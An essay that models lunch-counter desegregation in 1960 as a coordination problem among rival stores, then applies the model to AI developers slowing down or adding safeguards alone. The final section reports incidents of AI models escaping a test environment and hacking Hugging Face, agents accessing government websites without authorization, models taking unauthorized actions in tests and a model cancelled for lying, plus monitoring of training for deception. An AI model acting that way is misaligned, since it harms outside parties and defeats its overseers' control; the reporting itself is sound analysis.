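The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices of this kind in general in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He began with professional hockey players, who mostly played without helmets even after a stick injured Teddy Green's brain. One player told *Newsweek* he knew it was foolish not to wear one, "But I don't—because the other guys don't." He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. After seeing Green, Don Awrey said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that he did not.

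Schelling looked at either-or choices where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way, and divided the bad outcomes into two groups. In the first, the better outcome enforces itself once people reach it or confidently expect it. In the second, people need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. The six stores are in the first group when *r* is 0.4 and in the second when *r* is 1. Hockey helmets could belong to either group, depending on why players go without them. A player who fears only ridicule will keep his helmet on once everyone has one, but a player who thinks a helmet slows him down will be tempted to take it off.

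Schelling also asked how few members a group needs to gain by cooperating while everyone else carries on as before. He called this minimum *k*, and on the illustrative street it is four. If four stores desegregate and two do not, each of the four loses 5 + 30 × 0.4 = 17, which is less than the 20 it was losing before. But with *r* = 0.4, a member that dropped out while the others stayed in would lose only 12.8, so a settlement can be unstable even when it leaves every member better off than before.

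Some groups can already hold their members to a decision, and Schelling's examples include unions and trade associations. The Kansas City Merchants' Association was such a group. Schelling warned that organized cooperation is not always good for other people, as when racketeers enforce silence, bigots organize a boycott or conspirators organize a monopoly.

He also pointed out that the way people come to a choice can change how much they lose by it, which the model leaves out. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but a baseball player wearing the batting helmet his league requires does not. A merchant who desegregated along with everyone else on an agreed day was probably in a similar position, since customers could not easily read the decision as his personal opinion. This would lower *b* itself, not only the part of the loss that depends on rivals.

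### When stores differ

So far the six stores have been identical. Suppose instead that *r* = 0.4 and that their disruption costs are 36, 32, 28, 25, 21 and 18. The store with a disruption cost of 36 concedes alone, because its full cost of conceding is 35. That lowers the full cost for the next store to 31.4, which is less than its disruption cost of 32, so it concedes too. Each concession lowers the full cost for the next store in the same way, until all six have desegregated without any agreement.

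If the disruption cost at the second store were 31 instead of 32, the chain would stop after the first store. All six stores would still gain from moving together, since each has a disruption cost above 17, and a shared date would let them do so.

Acting together also reduces the pressure that protesters need to apply. If the stores desegregate one at a time, their disruption costs must exceed 35, 31.4, 27.8, 24.2, 20.6 and 17, a total of 156. If all six desegregate together, each store's cost has to exceed only 17, for a total of 102, about a third less. The stores benefit too, because none has to be the only one in town with a desegregated counter for a time.

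### Protesters as enforcers

In the prisoner's dilemma version, the stores need somebody to make holding out unprofitable. They could try to punish the holdout themselves, but the protesters are already doing something close to that. Six stores each bear a disruption cost of 20, for a total of 120. When five settle, their picketers can move to the sixth. If this raises the sixth store's disruption cost above 35, it does better to concede even with *r* = 1.

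That requires shifting to the holdout a little more than 15 of the 100 that the settled stores no longer bear. Not all of the 100 can move, because some customers may already be boycotting the sixth store and its counter has a limited number of seats to occupy. But pickets, reporters' attention and the sympathizers who avoid crossing a picket line can all move.

If the stores expect protesters to concentrate on the last holdout, the protesters may never have to do it. Each manager can see that the last segregated store will get all the trouble, and so prefers to settle with the rest. The protesters then enforce an agreement among businesses that may dislike them. Merchants who have settled have a reason to want the movement to stay strong, at least until the last competitor has joined. The Hecht-May executives who wanted students to picket their competitors in Baltimore seem to have understood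 this.

The 30-day truces in San Antonio and Galveston had the opposite effect. They reduced the holdouts' disruption cost to roughly zero while the other stores were already serving everyone. In the model, no holdout would concede during such a truce. But the truces had an end date, so a holdout could expect to keep the extra trade for only a month.

A movement that could impose losses of more than 35 on any one store would not strictly need a settlement. It could force one store to open, then move on to the next, and return to any store that went back on its word. This is roughly the argument for concentrating on Woolworth's. But the first store would lose up to 35 in the process instead of 5, so it would have good reason to resist for as long as it could.

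### Promises that count only if others promise too

Merchants who cannot count on the protesters can try to make their own decisions depend on one another's. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains how, using the example of a town that needs a flood dike. If everyone helps to build it, each resident gains 900. A resident who stays home while the others build it gains 950. One who works while the others stay home loses 100 in wasted effort, and if nobody works, nobody gains anything. So everyone stays home and the town floods.

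The mayor can announce that work will start only if enough people turn up. Nobody then risks wasting effort, but a resident who stays home still gets 950 if the others build the dike. The mayor can instead announce that work will start only if every resident agrees. Staying home then means a flood, so each resident chooses between 900 and nothing.

An agreement in which each pledge takes effect only if enough others pledge is called an assurance contract. On the street with *r* = 1, each manager could sign a promise to desegregate on a certain Tuesday if all six sign. A manager could then no longer gain 10 by refusing and running the only segregated counter, because the promises take effect only with all six signatures. If the other five sign, the sixth loses 5 by signing and 20 by refusing.

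Such a promise solves the problem of who goes first. Each store would still be tempted to defect once the others had opened, and preventing that would take monitoring and penalties over time.

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) works out the theory for contributions of money, using the example of neighbors who want a streetlight. Each offers any amount, and a collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund. If the light costs 1 and two neighbors each value it at 0.6, neither would pay for it alone. But if each offers 0.5, they get the light, and neither can gain by offering less.

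There is also an equilibrium in which both offer nothing, because neither will pay the whole cost alone. Bagnoli and Lipman argued that sensible people would not end up there. No neighbor has a good reason to offer more than 0.6, so each can see that they probably won't get the light unless they offer at least 0.4. Offering less than 0.4 can never do better than offering more, and once the neighbors rule out such offers, they always buy the light. The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman called a very strong assumption.

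They also found that the simple version can fail when people can choose how much to buy. Suppose two neighbors each value a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7, and that one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Two lights are worth buying, but at least one neighbor must pay 1 or more. That neighbor can cut the offer by 1, lose only the second light, and come out 0.3 ahead. The contract works best when a small shortfall cancels the whole purchase. For merchants, this favors agreeing to a specific act on a set day over promising to make progress, which each store could cut back a little at a time.

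Tabarrok was less confident that people would avoid the equilibrium in which nobody signs. If signing takes even a small effort, such as walking to the town hall, residents who expect the others to stay home will stay home too, so nobody signs. He proposed that if the contract fails for lack of signatures, everyone who signed gets a payment. This gives residents a reason to sign even if they expect the contract to fail. If the contract requires every signature, signing is the better choice whatever the others do, because a signer gets either the payment or the dike. If everyone signs, even just for the payment, the contract succeeds and no payment is made.

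### What happened in experiments

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested these contracts with students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to a project, and each student knew only what the project was worth to them personally. Every project was worth well over 300 to the group as a whole. Under an ordinary assurance contract with refunds, the groups funded only 43.5 percent of the projects.

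The students could see pledges as they came in. Those who saw little early cooperation were less likely to pledge in the second minute, and groups that started slowly rarely recovered. This looks much like the equilibrium Bagnoli and Lipman hoped to rule out, although their proof does not strictly cover students who did not know each other's values.

Adding a bonus of 20 percent of each pledge, payable if the project failed, raised the success rate to 60.5 percent. Limiting the bonus to pledges made in the first minute raised it to 67.0 percent, though the difference between the two bonuses could easily be due to chance. Failed projects also came closer to the target when there was a bonus. They fell short by an average of 86 without one, 29 with the bonus available throughout, and 50 with the early bonus. When the bonus lasted the full two minutes, many students waited until the last seconds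 to pledge and sometimes misjudged how much the others would give.

*Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog where Tabarrok writes, summarizes a newer experiment that comes closer to the merchants' situation. Owners of separate assets decided whether to accept an offer that would go through only if enough of them accepted, and an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. When owners who accepted would get a bonus if the deal failed, groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often by the second half of the sessions, and total sales were 35 percent higher.

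It is less clear who would pay a bonus to a store. The protesters could offer one in kind by promising to go easier on the stores that had signed if a settlement fell through. In the model, a manager who expected failure would then sign to reduce a disruption cost of 20, and one who expected success would sign to lose only 5. There seems to be no record of a movement making this offer explicitly.

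Bonuses have limits when people's values are private. Tabarrok worked out a case with many people whose values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and found that the contract that earns its organizer the most succeeds only about half the time. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such contracts usually cannot raise large sums, because it is hard to find many people who are certain to value the good above some minimum. A handful of downtown stores is an easier case than a large public, since the managers know one another and can estimate each other's losses.

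### The veto problem

Requiring every store to join removes the reward for holding out, but it also gives each store a veto. Suppose five stores are ready to concede, but the sixth has almost no protesters outside, so its disruption cost is only 4. Even if all its rivals desegregated and it captured none of their trade, it would lose 5 by conceding and only 4 by refusing. If the promise requires all six, the other five would each lose 20 instead of 5 when the sixth refuses, a combined extra loss of 75. An owner who believes in segregation could also block the agreement, and one who privately wants to settle could threaten to block it to get better terms.

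In earlier experiments reviewed in Reischmann (2015), *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, requiring unanimous approval seemed to lower contributions overall. Buyers who need several adjoining plots of land have a similar problem, because any owner can block the project. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* describes laboratory experiments in which, contrary to the usual view, sellers generally did not gain by being the last to bargain. It still concludes that fully overcoming the problem may take subsidies or compulsory purchase. The experiments had only two sellers, who lost nothing by delaying, so the results may be a poor guide to how six stores losing money every week would behave.

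The managers could instead promise to open if at least five of the six sign, so that no single store can block the settlement. When *r* is 0.4 and all six have a disruption cost of 20, the remaining store will want to join once the other five have committed, because its full cost is now 17. When *r* is 1, it will prefer to stay out and gain 10. Every manager will then hope to be the one left out, so too few may sign. Concentrated pressure helps most here. If the protesters make it known that any store left out will face a disruption cost of more than 35, no store will want to stay out, and the managers can safely settle without requiring all six to sign.

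### "I will if you will"

Conditional promises can also fail when everyone makes them sincerely. Suppose the managers of Woolworth and Kress each promise to desegregate if the other does. Both could stay segregated for years without breaking their word, because neither condition would have been met. Schelling described people stuck in this way, with no one willing to switch first without confidence that enough others would follow.

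Reischmann tested a conditional rule with groups of five students over 20 rounds. In each round, every student could keep ten points or put them into a common project that returned six points to each member. The rule let a student offer to contribute if at least a chosen number of others did. If all five said "if at least four others do", then everyone contributing and nobody contributing would both satisfy the offers. The computer broke the tie by picking the outcome with the most contributions, so all five contributed. If three students asked for two others, one asked for four, and one refused outright, the first three contributed and the other two did not, because no student had a veto over the rest.

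Groups that used this rule contributed significantly more than groups in which students could only say yes or no, and most of the difference appeared in the last ten rounds. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) reported the same advantage in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, whether or not students knew each other's stakes. However, the software carried out every offer, so no student could break a promise.

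The merchants had no software, so somebody had to collect the offers and tell the managers when the conditions had been met. This could be a go-between or one of the managers. It also helps if each promise depends on the other managers' promises instead of their actions. A manager who promises to open on Tuesday if Kress has agreed by Monday to do the same can find out whether Kress has agreed before either store serves anyone, while a manager who promises to open when Kress opens has to wait for Kress to go first.

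## Did acting together bring the concessions about?

Merchants acted together because they feared that white customers would leave an integrated lunch counter for a segregated one nearby. If they were wrong, they needed better information more than an agreement. Even if they were right, stores in the cities with agreements might have conceded without one, perhaps a few months later, because the protests there were stronger or the white opposition was weaker.

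### Would white customers have gone elsewhere?

The chairman of the committee that tried to settle the Greensboro sit-ins said merchants expected to lose so many customers "to the nonintegrated eating establishments in our city" that a profitable food department would start losing money. Business owners outside the South had similar worries. In 1948 Victor Green, a Harlem postal worker who published a travel guide for Black motorists, looked for businesses to list in Dickinson, North Dakota. A resident told him that several owners were glad to serve Black customers but did not want to advertise it because some of their regulars were prejudiced. Cook, Jones and colleagues quote both accounts in *The Evolution of Access to Public Accommodations in the United States* (2023).

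These economists counted the hotels, restaurants and gas stations listed in each county in Green's guides, known as the Green Books, and used the Census of Business to work out how many were not listed. They then calculated the ratio of non-discriminatory to discriminatory businesses for each county and trade.

In an early draft, *Competition and Discrimination in Public Accommodations*, Cook, Jones and colleagues (2021) model firms that have no prejudice of their own and care only about profit. Some white customers dislike being served alongside Black customers, so a firm that serves everyone gains Black customers but loses some white ones to segregated competitors. In the newest version, *Competition and Consumer Discrimination*, Jones, Logan and colleagues (2025) show that the ratio of non-discriminatory to discriminatory firms should be proportional to the ratio of Black to white customers.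 The model therefore predicts that if a county loses white customers, more of its businesses will serve everyone.

Black families may have moved to places that already treated them better, so comparing counties would not test this. The economists needed a change in the white population that was unrelated to local attitudes, so they used white deaths in the Second World War. Which drafted men died was largely a matter of chance, and the army kept most Black soldiers out of combat, so counties with many casualties lost mainly white customers. As a second test, the economists used Black migration to counties outside the South.

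In *Appendix For Competition and Consumer Discrimination in Public Accommodations*, Jones, Logan and colleagues (2025) repeat the estimates with controls for farmland, manufacturing, Black incomes, the spread of the NAACP and other possible confounders. The table gives the range of results. Each figure is the extra growth in the ratio of non-discriminatory to discriminatory businesses associated with a 10 percent larger increase in the Black-to-white population ratio.

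| | Using war casualties (whole country) | Using Black migration (outside the South) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 2.2 to 4.0% | 7.7 to 9.3% |
| Eating and drinking places | 0.3 to 0.9% | 2.1 to 2.6% (weak evidence) |
| Gas stations | About 0.1% (could be zero) | About 0.9% (could be zero) |

Businesses responded to who their customers were, but not by much, and the response was especially small among eating places, the closest match to a lunch counter. The results also depend somewhat on method. When the economists used the raw change in NAACP chapters instead of the compressed scale they preferred, the casualty estimates were no longer statistically significant for any of the three trades.

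The most important finding for the merchants, from Jones and colleagues, is that non-discrimination grew mainly in the least competitive markets, where white customers had the fewest other places to go. This suggests that much of the loss businesses expected from integrating was *R*, the part of the concession cost that goes to rivals, because the number of rivals would have made little difference if white customers had simply stayed home. If all the stores on a street agree to integrate, each is in roughly the position of a store without competitors, at least as far as segregation is concerned.

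Another possible explanation is that a business with little competition usually earns more, so its owner can better afford to lose a few customers, wherever they go. For hotels, the growth came mainly in counties that already had a Green Book listing in 1939. Seeing a neighbor go first may have encouraged owners there, or Green may just have had better contacts.

Jones and colleagues also collected more than 25,000 prices and found that hotels open to Black guests charged more than segregated ones in the same local market. There were so many segregated hotels that competition kept them from charging white guests much extra for segregation. The few hotels that welcomed Black guests had little competition for those guests. A business that integrated alone could therefore gain customers who had few alternatives, an advantage it would have to share if its rivals integrated too. The six-store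 model leaves this out, so it probably overstates somewhat how much better it was to concede together than alone.

The Green Books are an imperfect measure because more listings in a county could mean that more businesses welcomed Black travelers or that travelers there had more need of a guide. The 2021 draft reported that listings, adjusted for Black population, were more common in states with more discrimination, while the published article reported the opposite. Most of the listings were outside the South, and the population analysis stops in 1955, five years before the Greensboro sit-ins. The study is good evidence that white customers' preferences influenced businesses across the country, but it can't be used to estimate how many customers Curly Harris would have lost to Kress.

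### What happened to sales

Reports after the stores desegregated were mostly positive. The Southern Regional Council found no violence or lost business in any of the cities whose merchants had agreed to desegregate by August 1960, according to *Stories of Struggle*. The council had a reason to report good news because it wanted other cities to follow, but merchants in Nashville, San Antonio and Galveston gave similar accounts. Looking at a longer period, the economic historian Gavin Wright found in *Sharing the Prize* (2013) that retail sales in the South rose substantially after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that business owners may have been wrong about how desegregation would affect their profits.

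However, these figures come from places where most or all of the competing stores had desegregated. At best they show that *U*, the loss a store takes whatever its rivals do, was small. Harris was afraid of *R*, and a manager could have been right to fear desegregating alone even if sales did not fall once every store had desegregated. Cook and colleagues similarly note that a ban on discrimination left white customers no segregated competitor to switch to. Southern incomes were also growing quickly in the 1960s, which would have raised retail sales in any case.

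Only accounts of stores that conceded before their rivals can show what conceding alone cost, and there are few of them. The Woolworth manager in Corpus Christi noticed no loss, and Hochschild-Kohn's restaurant in Baltimore lost trade only temporarily. Both outcomes are much milder than the closure Harris predicted. But the stores that conceded first probably had the least to lose.

Cinemas in Washington, D.C., fit the argument less well. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld an old law against discrimination in the city's restaurants, and the authorities began to enforce a ban on segregation. The economists Gil and Marion, whose work Cook and colleagues summarize, found that the cinemas' profits fell as a result. The ban covered the whole city, so white customers could not switch to a segregated cinema nearby within it. They may have stayed home or driven to one in Maryland or Virginia. If they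 stayed home, *U* was substantial, and no agreement among the cinemas could have removed it. If they drove to the suburbs, the ban covered too small an area to stop them switching. Birmingham's stores also lost thousands of charge accounts although they desegregated together, so the quiet openings in Texas and Nashville should not be taken as typical of the whole South.

### Cities that settled and cities that did not

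White customers' preferences gave merchants a reason to want an agreement. Whether the agreements caused the concessions is harder to say, because the cities that had them were different to begin with. Corpus Christi's schools were already integrated, and Galveston could find eleven prominent white residents to mediate. White customers in such a city would probably also accept an integrated lunch counter, so the mediators may be a sign that conceding cost merchants little as much as a cause of agreement.

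The best study of what led stores to desegregate examines the effect of protest. Biggs and Andrews collected data on 334 Southern cities and compared whether those with and without sit-ins in 1960 desegregated over the next two years. They also faced a selection problem, because the conditions that help students organize a sit-in may also make merchants more willing to give way. After they controlled for the strength of local movement organizations, the political environment and economic conditions, sit-ins still made desegregation much more likely. According to Contexts, a sociology magazine, sit-ins also helped bring about desegregation in the surrounding area, and success was more likely where opposition was weak and the economic targets were vulnerable.

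This is strong evidence that the cost of disruption mattered. It is not direct evidence about coordination, because it compares cities with and without protests rather than cities where merchants agreed on a date and cities where they gave in one at a time. If agreements came mostly where the protests were strongest, the protests could explain both the agreements and the concessions.

The three Texas cities moved in March and April 1960, followed by Nashville in May and Winston-Salem and Greensboro in July. Stories of Struggle reports that merchants in 27 more Southern cities had agreed to desegregate their counters by August. The announcement by four national chains that October covered 112 cities. The two counts may not cover the same things, but if they are roughly comparable, the number of cities tripled in about two months, which is very fast for local committees working separately.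 Decisions at the chains' head offices probably account for a good part of the increase. That was also coordination, but among a few national companies across many towns rather than among the stores on one street.

South Carolina's stores did not concede that spring. In Orangeburg, the Kress store removed its counter seats rather than serve Black students, and customers doused the students with mustard and ketchup. In Columbia, about 300 students spent two hours on March 3 going to ten targets on and around Main Street. Managers roped off their counters, and downtown businesses put up signs reading "Carry Out Service Only". One student was served at McCrory's because the waitress thought he was white. He passed the food to a darker-skinned companion, and the manager turned off the lights and closed the store for an hour.

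Students in Columbia visited Woolworth, Kress, McCrory's and Walgreen's, among other stores. A month later the same four chains desegregated together in Galveston. Company policy can't explain why the Columbia stores did not, and neither can a narrow protest, since the students there targeted many competing stores. Local conditions are the most likely explanation. South Carolina police ordered students to leave as soon as they sat down and arrested those who stayed, which kept disruption short, while Galveston's police commissioner helped the stores to open peacefully. Perhaps a go-between could have brought Columbia's managers to agree anyway. But a manager there who expected little disruption and a hostile white public had no strong reason to concede, alone or with other stores.

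### Comparisons within one city

Greensboro avoids some of these problems because its lunch counters and restaurants served the same white population. The variety stores desegregated together, by agreement, in July 1960. The restaurants made no such agreement, and fewer than a dozen of the city's eating places had desegregated before the protests of 1963, according to *Looking Back on the Fight for Equal Access to Public Accommodations*, a history from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. The agreement may not explain the difference, however, because the students had put most of their pressure on the variety stores.

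In 1963 protesters put pressure on the restaurants. By May more than 700 protesters were in jail, and on May 22 some 2,000 people marched silently downtown. The mayor appointed a negotiating committee and later called for all public accommodations to desegregate. By that fall the share of desegregated eating places had risen to a little over 25 percent. A large protest and the mayor's appeal had moved many restaurants that had not changed in three years, but most still refused. An agreement would have been harder to reach among restaurants than among variety stores because restaurants were more numerous and varied, and because they earned all their income from meals, while a variety store could lose its counter trade and still sell other goods.

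In Nashville, about four of the ten or so stores that the students had targeted held out after the May 1960 agreement. Many of the city's other restaurants were never part of the agreement, and demonstrations continued. EPI reports that protests in St. Augustine, Florida, opened several lunch counters in 1963, but much of the city stayed segregated, and a white mob attacked demonstrators on the beach the following summer.

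In Louisville, Kentucky, setting a shared date for desegregation did not work. Protesters began sit-ins there in February 1961 and boycotted the downtown stores, with particular success in the Easter season. In April the mayor announced a plan for all eating places to desegregate by May 1. The city council declined to pass an ordinance requiring this, and the protests went on for two more years, until the aldermen passed an ordinance in May 1963. The restaurants were under strong pressure and had a date, but they had no reason to believe that their competitors would keep to it.

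### Stores that followed without an agreement

Quite a few stores desegregated without coordinating, which suggests that coordination was not essential. Hutzler's competitors in Baltimore and the last two department stores in Kansas City followed stores that had already desegregated. In Oklahoma City, after a sit-in at the Katz Drugstore in 1958, protesters moved on to other lunch counters with mixed results, but within a few years more than 100 restaurants and lunch counters were serving Black customers.

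These cases fit the version of the six-store model in which each concession makes the next one cheaper. They support the idea that stores cared about what their rivals did, and they also show that a formal agreement was not always necessary. In cities where one store would have gone first and the rest would have followed, an agreement could only have changed the timing. (For a Black customer, a few months or years of "timing" was not a small thing.)

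A firm that conceded alone could also reverse its decision. In the early 1940s, students from Howard University protested at the John R. Thompson Restaurant in Washington. The owners seemed to give in, but they served Black customers for only a few days. Howard's president, afraid that a Congress dominated by Southerners would cut the university's funds, ordered the students to stop, which EPI says helped the owners resist. The restaurant remained segregated until the 1953 Supreme Court ruling in the case named after it. An agreement with the neighboring restaurants might have lasted longer, because each would have had less trade to win back by resegregating, but the students' withdrawal would have weakened that agreement too.

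Protest seems to have been the main reason Southern stores conceded, while coordination seems to have helped several stores under pressure concede sooner and with less damage. Coordination may have done more in Galveston and San Antonio, because managers there said openly that they would concede only if others did. There isn't enough evidence to say how many stores would eventually have conceded without an agreement.

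### Agreements and a rule for everyone

Cook and colleagues, the four economists who studied the Green Books, doubt that businesses would ever have ended segregation by themselves. Extrapolating from their casualty estimates, they calculated that the country would have needed "several world wars" before even a quarter of the businesses in an area served everyone equally. Trevon Logan, one of the four, concluded in Ohio Ag Connection's *How White Consumers Helped Drive Business Discrimination* that Black Americans would never have gained equality without the Civil Rights Act.

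The calculation is a good argument against waiting for the market to end segregation, but a weaker one against collective settlements. It covers years when few businesses faced sit-ins, and it measures only how owners reacted to a change in their customers. Protest and joint action together achieved far more between 1960 and 1963 than a shift in population could have. *Civil Rights in America*, a National Park Service study (Salvatore, Garcia and colleagues, 2004), reports that segregation in businesses that excluded Hispanic customers ended more often after pickets, boycotts and press attention than through landmark court decisions, unlike segregation in schools and housing.

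Still, Logan is probably right about full equality. By 1963 the settlements had opened many downtown lunch counters, but most of Greensboro's restaurants and whole towns elsewhere remained segregated. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 replaced these partial agreements with one rule for all competitors. Wright stresses that business owners themselves came to see a ban on segregation as the only way to be sure they could not lose white customers to a segregated rival. Even after the act passed, Southern establishments took several years to comply fully, according to EPI. In *The Regional Economic Impact of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, Wright (2015) credits the gains that followed to grassroots mobilization, legal activism and resolute enforcement as well as to the act.

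### What evidence would separate the explanations

The best evidence would be the chains' own sales records. Woolworth's had 300 Southern branches, some of which desegregated alone and some alongside their competitors. Monthly sales for each branch, matched to the dates when nearby lunch counters desegregated, would show how much trade a store lost by going first and whether that trade returned when the others followed. If branches that moved alone did as well as those that moved together, the merchants' fear was mistaken and coordination mainly reassured them. The comparison would have to allow for the likelihood that the managers most willing to move alone were in the towns with the least opposition.

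One could test whether the agreements changed more than the timing of desegregation by comparing cities with similar protests and similar white opposition, only some of which had a go-between whom both sides trusted. Ideally, chance would determine which cities had one, as when a respected minister happened to leave town a month before the sit-ins began. The agreements mostly affected timing if the cities without a go-between desegregated within a few months of the others, but did more if those cities were still segregated in 1963.

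Knowing which stores had pickets would also help. If pressure alone brought the concessions about, a store with few protesters should hold out longer than its neighbors. If the stores had an agreement, it might join them on the same day, because its willing competitors persuaded it or because it expected to be the next target. On the first day, the students visited four of the nine businesses in Galveston's written terms, and the other five opened on April 5 along with those four. The students may have reached the other five later, and a daily record of the sit-ins would show whether they did.

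## What does an AI developer lose by slowing down or adding safeguards alone?

A merchant conceded by serving everyone at the counter. Campaigners ask AI developers for several different concessions, and a company that lets auditors in gives up much less than one that stops training. The table divides what a developer loses by each concession into the part that may go to rivals (*R*) and the part it loses whatever rivals do (*U*). Developers have published few figures, so most entries are inferences.

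| Concession | What may go to rivals (*R*) | What the developer loses anyway (*U*) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Customers, if the findings are bad | Staff time, some privacy |
| Stronger safeguards | Some technical lead, as engineers and computing power leave research | The cost of the safeguards |
| Delayed release | Customers and publicity | Sales during the delay |
| Slower training | Technical lead, and later customers | Later income from the next model |
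| Pause | All of these, plus staff and investors | Income from new models, and the cost of idle chips |

### From audits to a pause

Audits are probably the safeguard a developer loses least by adopting alone. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with them. A rival gains little from this unless an evaluator finds something that scares customers away.

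Safeguards take computing power and engineers' time. OpenAI had long monitored the training runs it considered riskiest, and in August 2026 it extended its automated monitoring for signs of hacking or deception to more of its training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI would have to pay for that whatever its rivals did, but it also can't use the same computing power for research, so competitors gain some technical lead.

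Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features for a time, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A customer who wanted one of those features might have gotten it from another developer.

A delayed release gives competitors a chance to win customers, but the developer still has the model and can use it for its own research. The best-known example is from the summer of 2022, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by his own account, decided not to release a powerful model because he worried about the risks. Months later OpenAI released ChatGPT and, as Futurism puts it, "stole all the headlines". Nobody can say how much of ChatGPT's success Anthropic would have had if it had released first.

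Slowing training sets a developer back more because it delays the next model. The developer can lose its technical lead first and its customers some months later. A full pause has the same effect for longer, and researchers who want to work on the most advanced models may leave for a company that is still building them.

### The argument that a lone pause only changes the leader

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, which says that slowing AI development would probably be good if it gave society more time to prepare. But if one developer paused alone, the others would keep training, and eventually one of them would have the most capable model. The pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the institute thinks is missing. If the new leader were less careful than the old one,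 everyone could be less safe.

A company that pauses AI development alone may also do less good for the world than a store that desegregated alone. When the Woolworth's in Corpus Christi opened its lunch counter to Black customers in 1958, they could eat there whatever Kress did. But if the main danger from AI comes from the most advanced model anyone has trained, one company's pause does not remove a share of the danger in the same way.

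The argument is weaker for harm that a company's own models already cause. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better containment at OpenAI protects companies like Hugging Face even if no competitor follows.

The argument also depends on who counts as careful. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gave illustrative odds. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things go well if it builds the most advanced AI first, but only a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. It would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But every developer can assume that the 80 percent applies to itself. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may believe it is more careful than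 its competitors, and so each keeps going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training, and no company paused.

The argument is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a version of it in February, when the company was loosening its safety policy. He said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He may be right, but a developer that had no intention of slowing down would have said the same thing.

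In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that restraint by the leader alone would, by definition, keep the frontier from advancing. The company with the top model would agree not to use it for advanced AI research, while everyone else had access to it. But a competitor could use the top model to build a better one and become the leader, so the rule would slow progress only if each new leader obeyed it too.

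### OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, August and September 2026

On August 18, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding success.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but work on customer products continued. OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

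OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company preparing to sell shares at a reported valuation of about a trillion dollars, so the delay to its research must have mattered more.

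At first Anthropic looked like a holdout. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the two companies' release schedules might diverge. Around the beginning of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after its own models had taken unauthorized actions during tests. So the two companies seem to have slowed at about the same time, and OpenAI probably lost less ground to Anthropic than outsiders could have known in August.

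The pause seems to have helped OpenAI keep some of its staff. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. In the terms used for the merchants, those departures are a disruption cost, which the pause reduced by Freedman's account.

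OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. The following week it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI was concerned about unauthorized behavior.

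GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, would have been a major improvement at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had launched its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month and two other models the week before, so customers still had new models to use. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). OpenAI therefore seems to have lost about a month of sales of a better model. Nobody has published figures on how many customers it lost in that month, if any.

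### Anthropic's delay and its share price

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

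Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, its researchers will not use the new model to make future models more capable, though they can use it for safety and security work. They can presumably keep using the previous model, so with each wait the company loses two weeks of the new model's advantage over the old one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists other steps, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. More than 100 additional employees, including some of the senior people who build its models, are moving to safety and security work. Amodei called the steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

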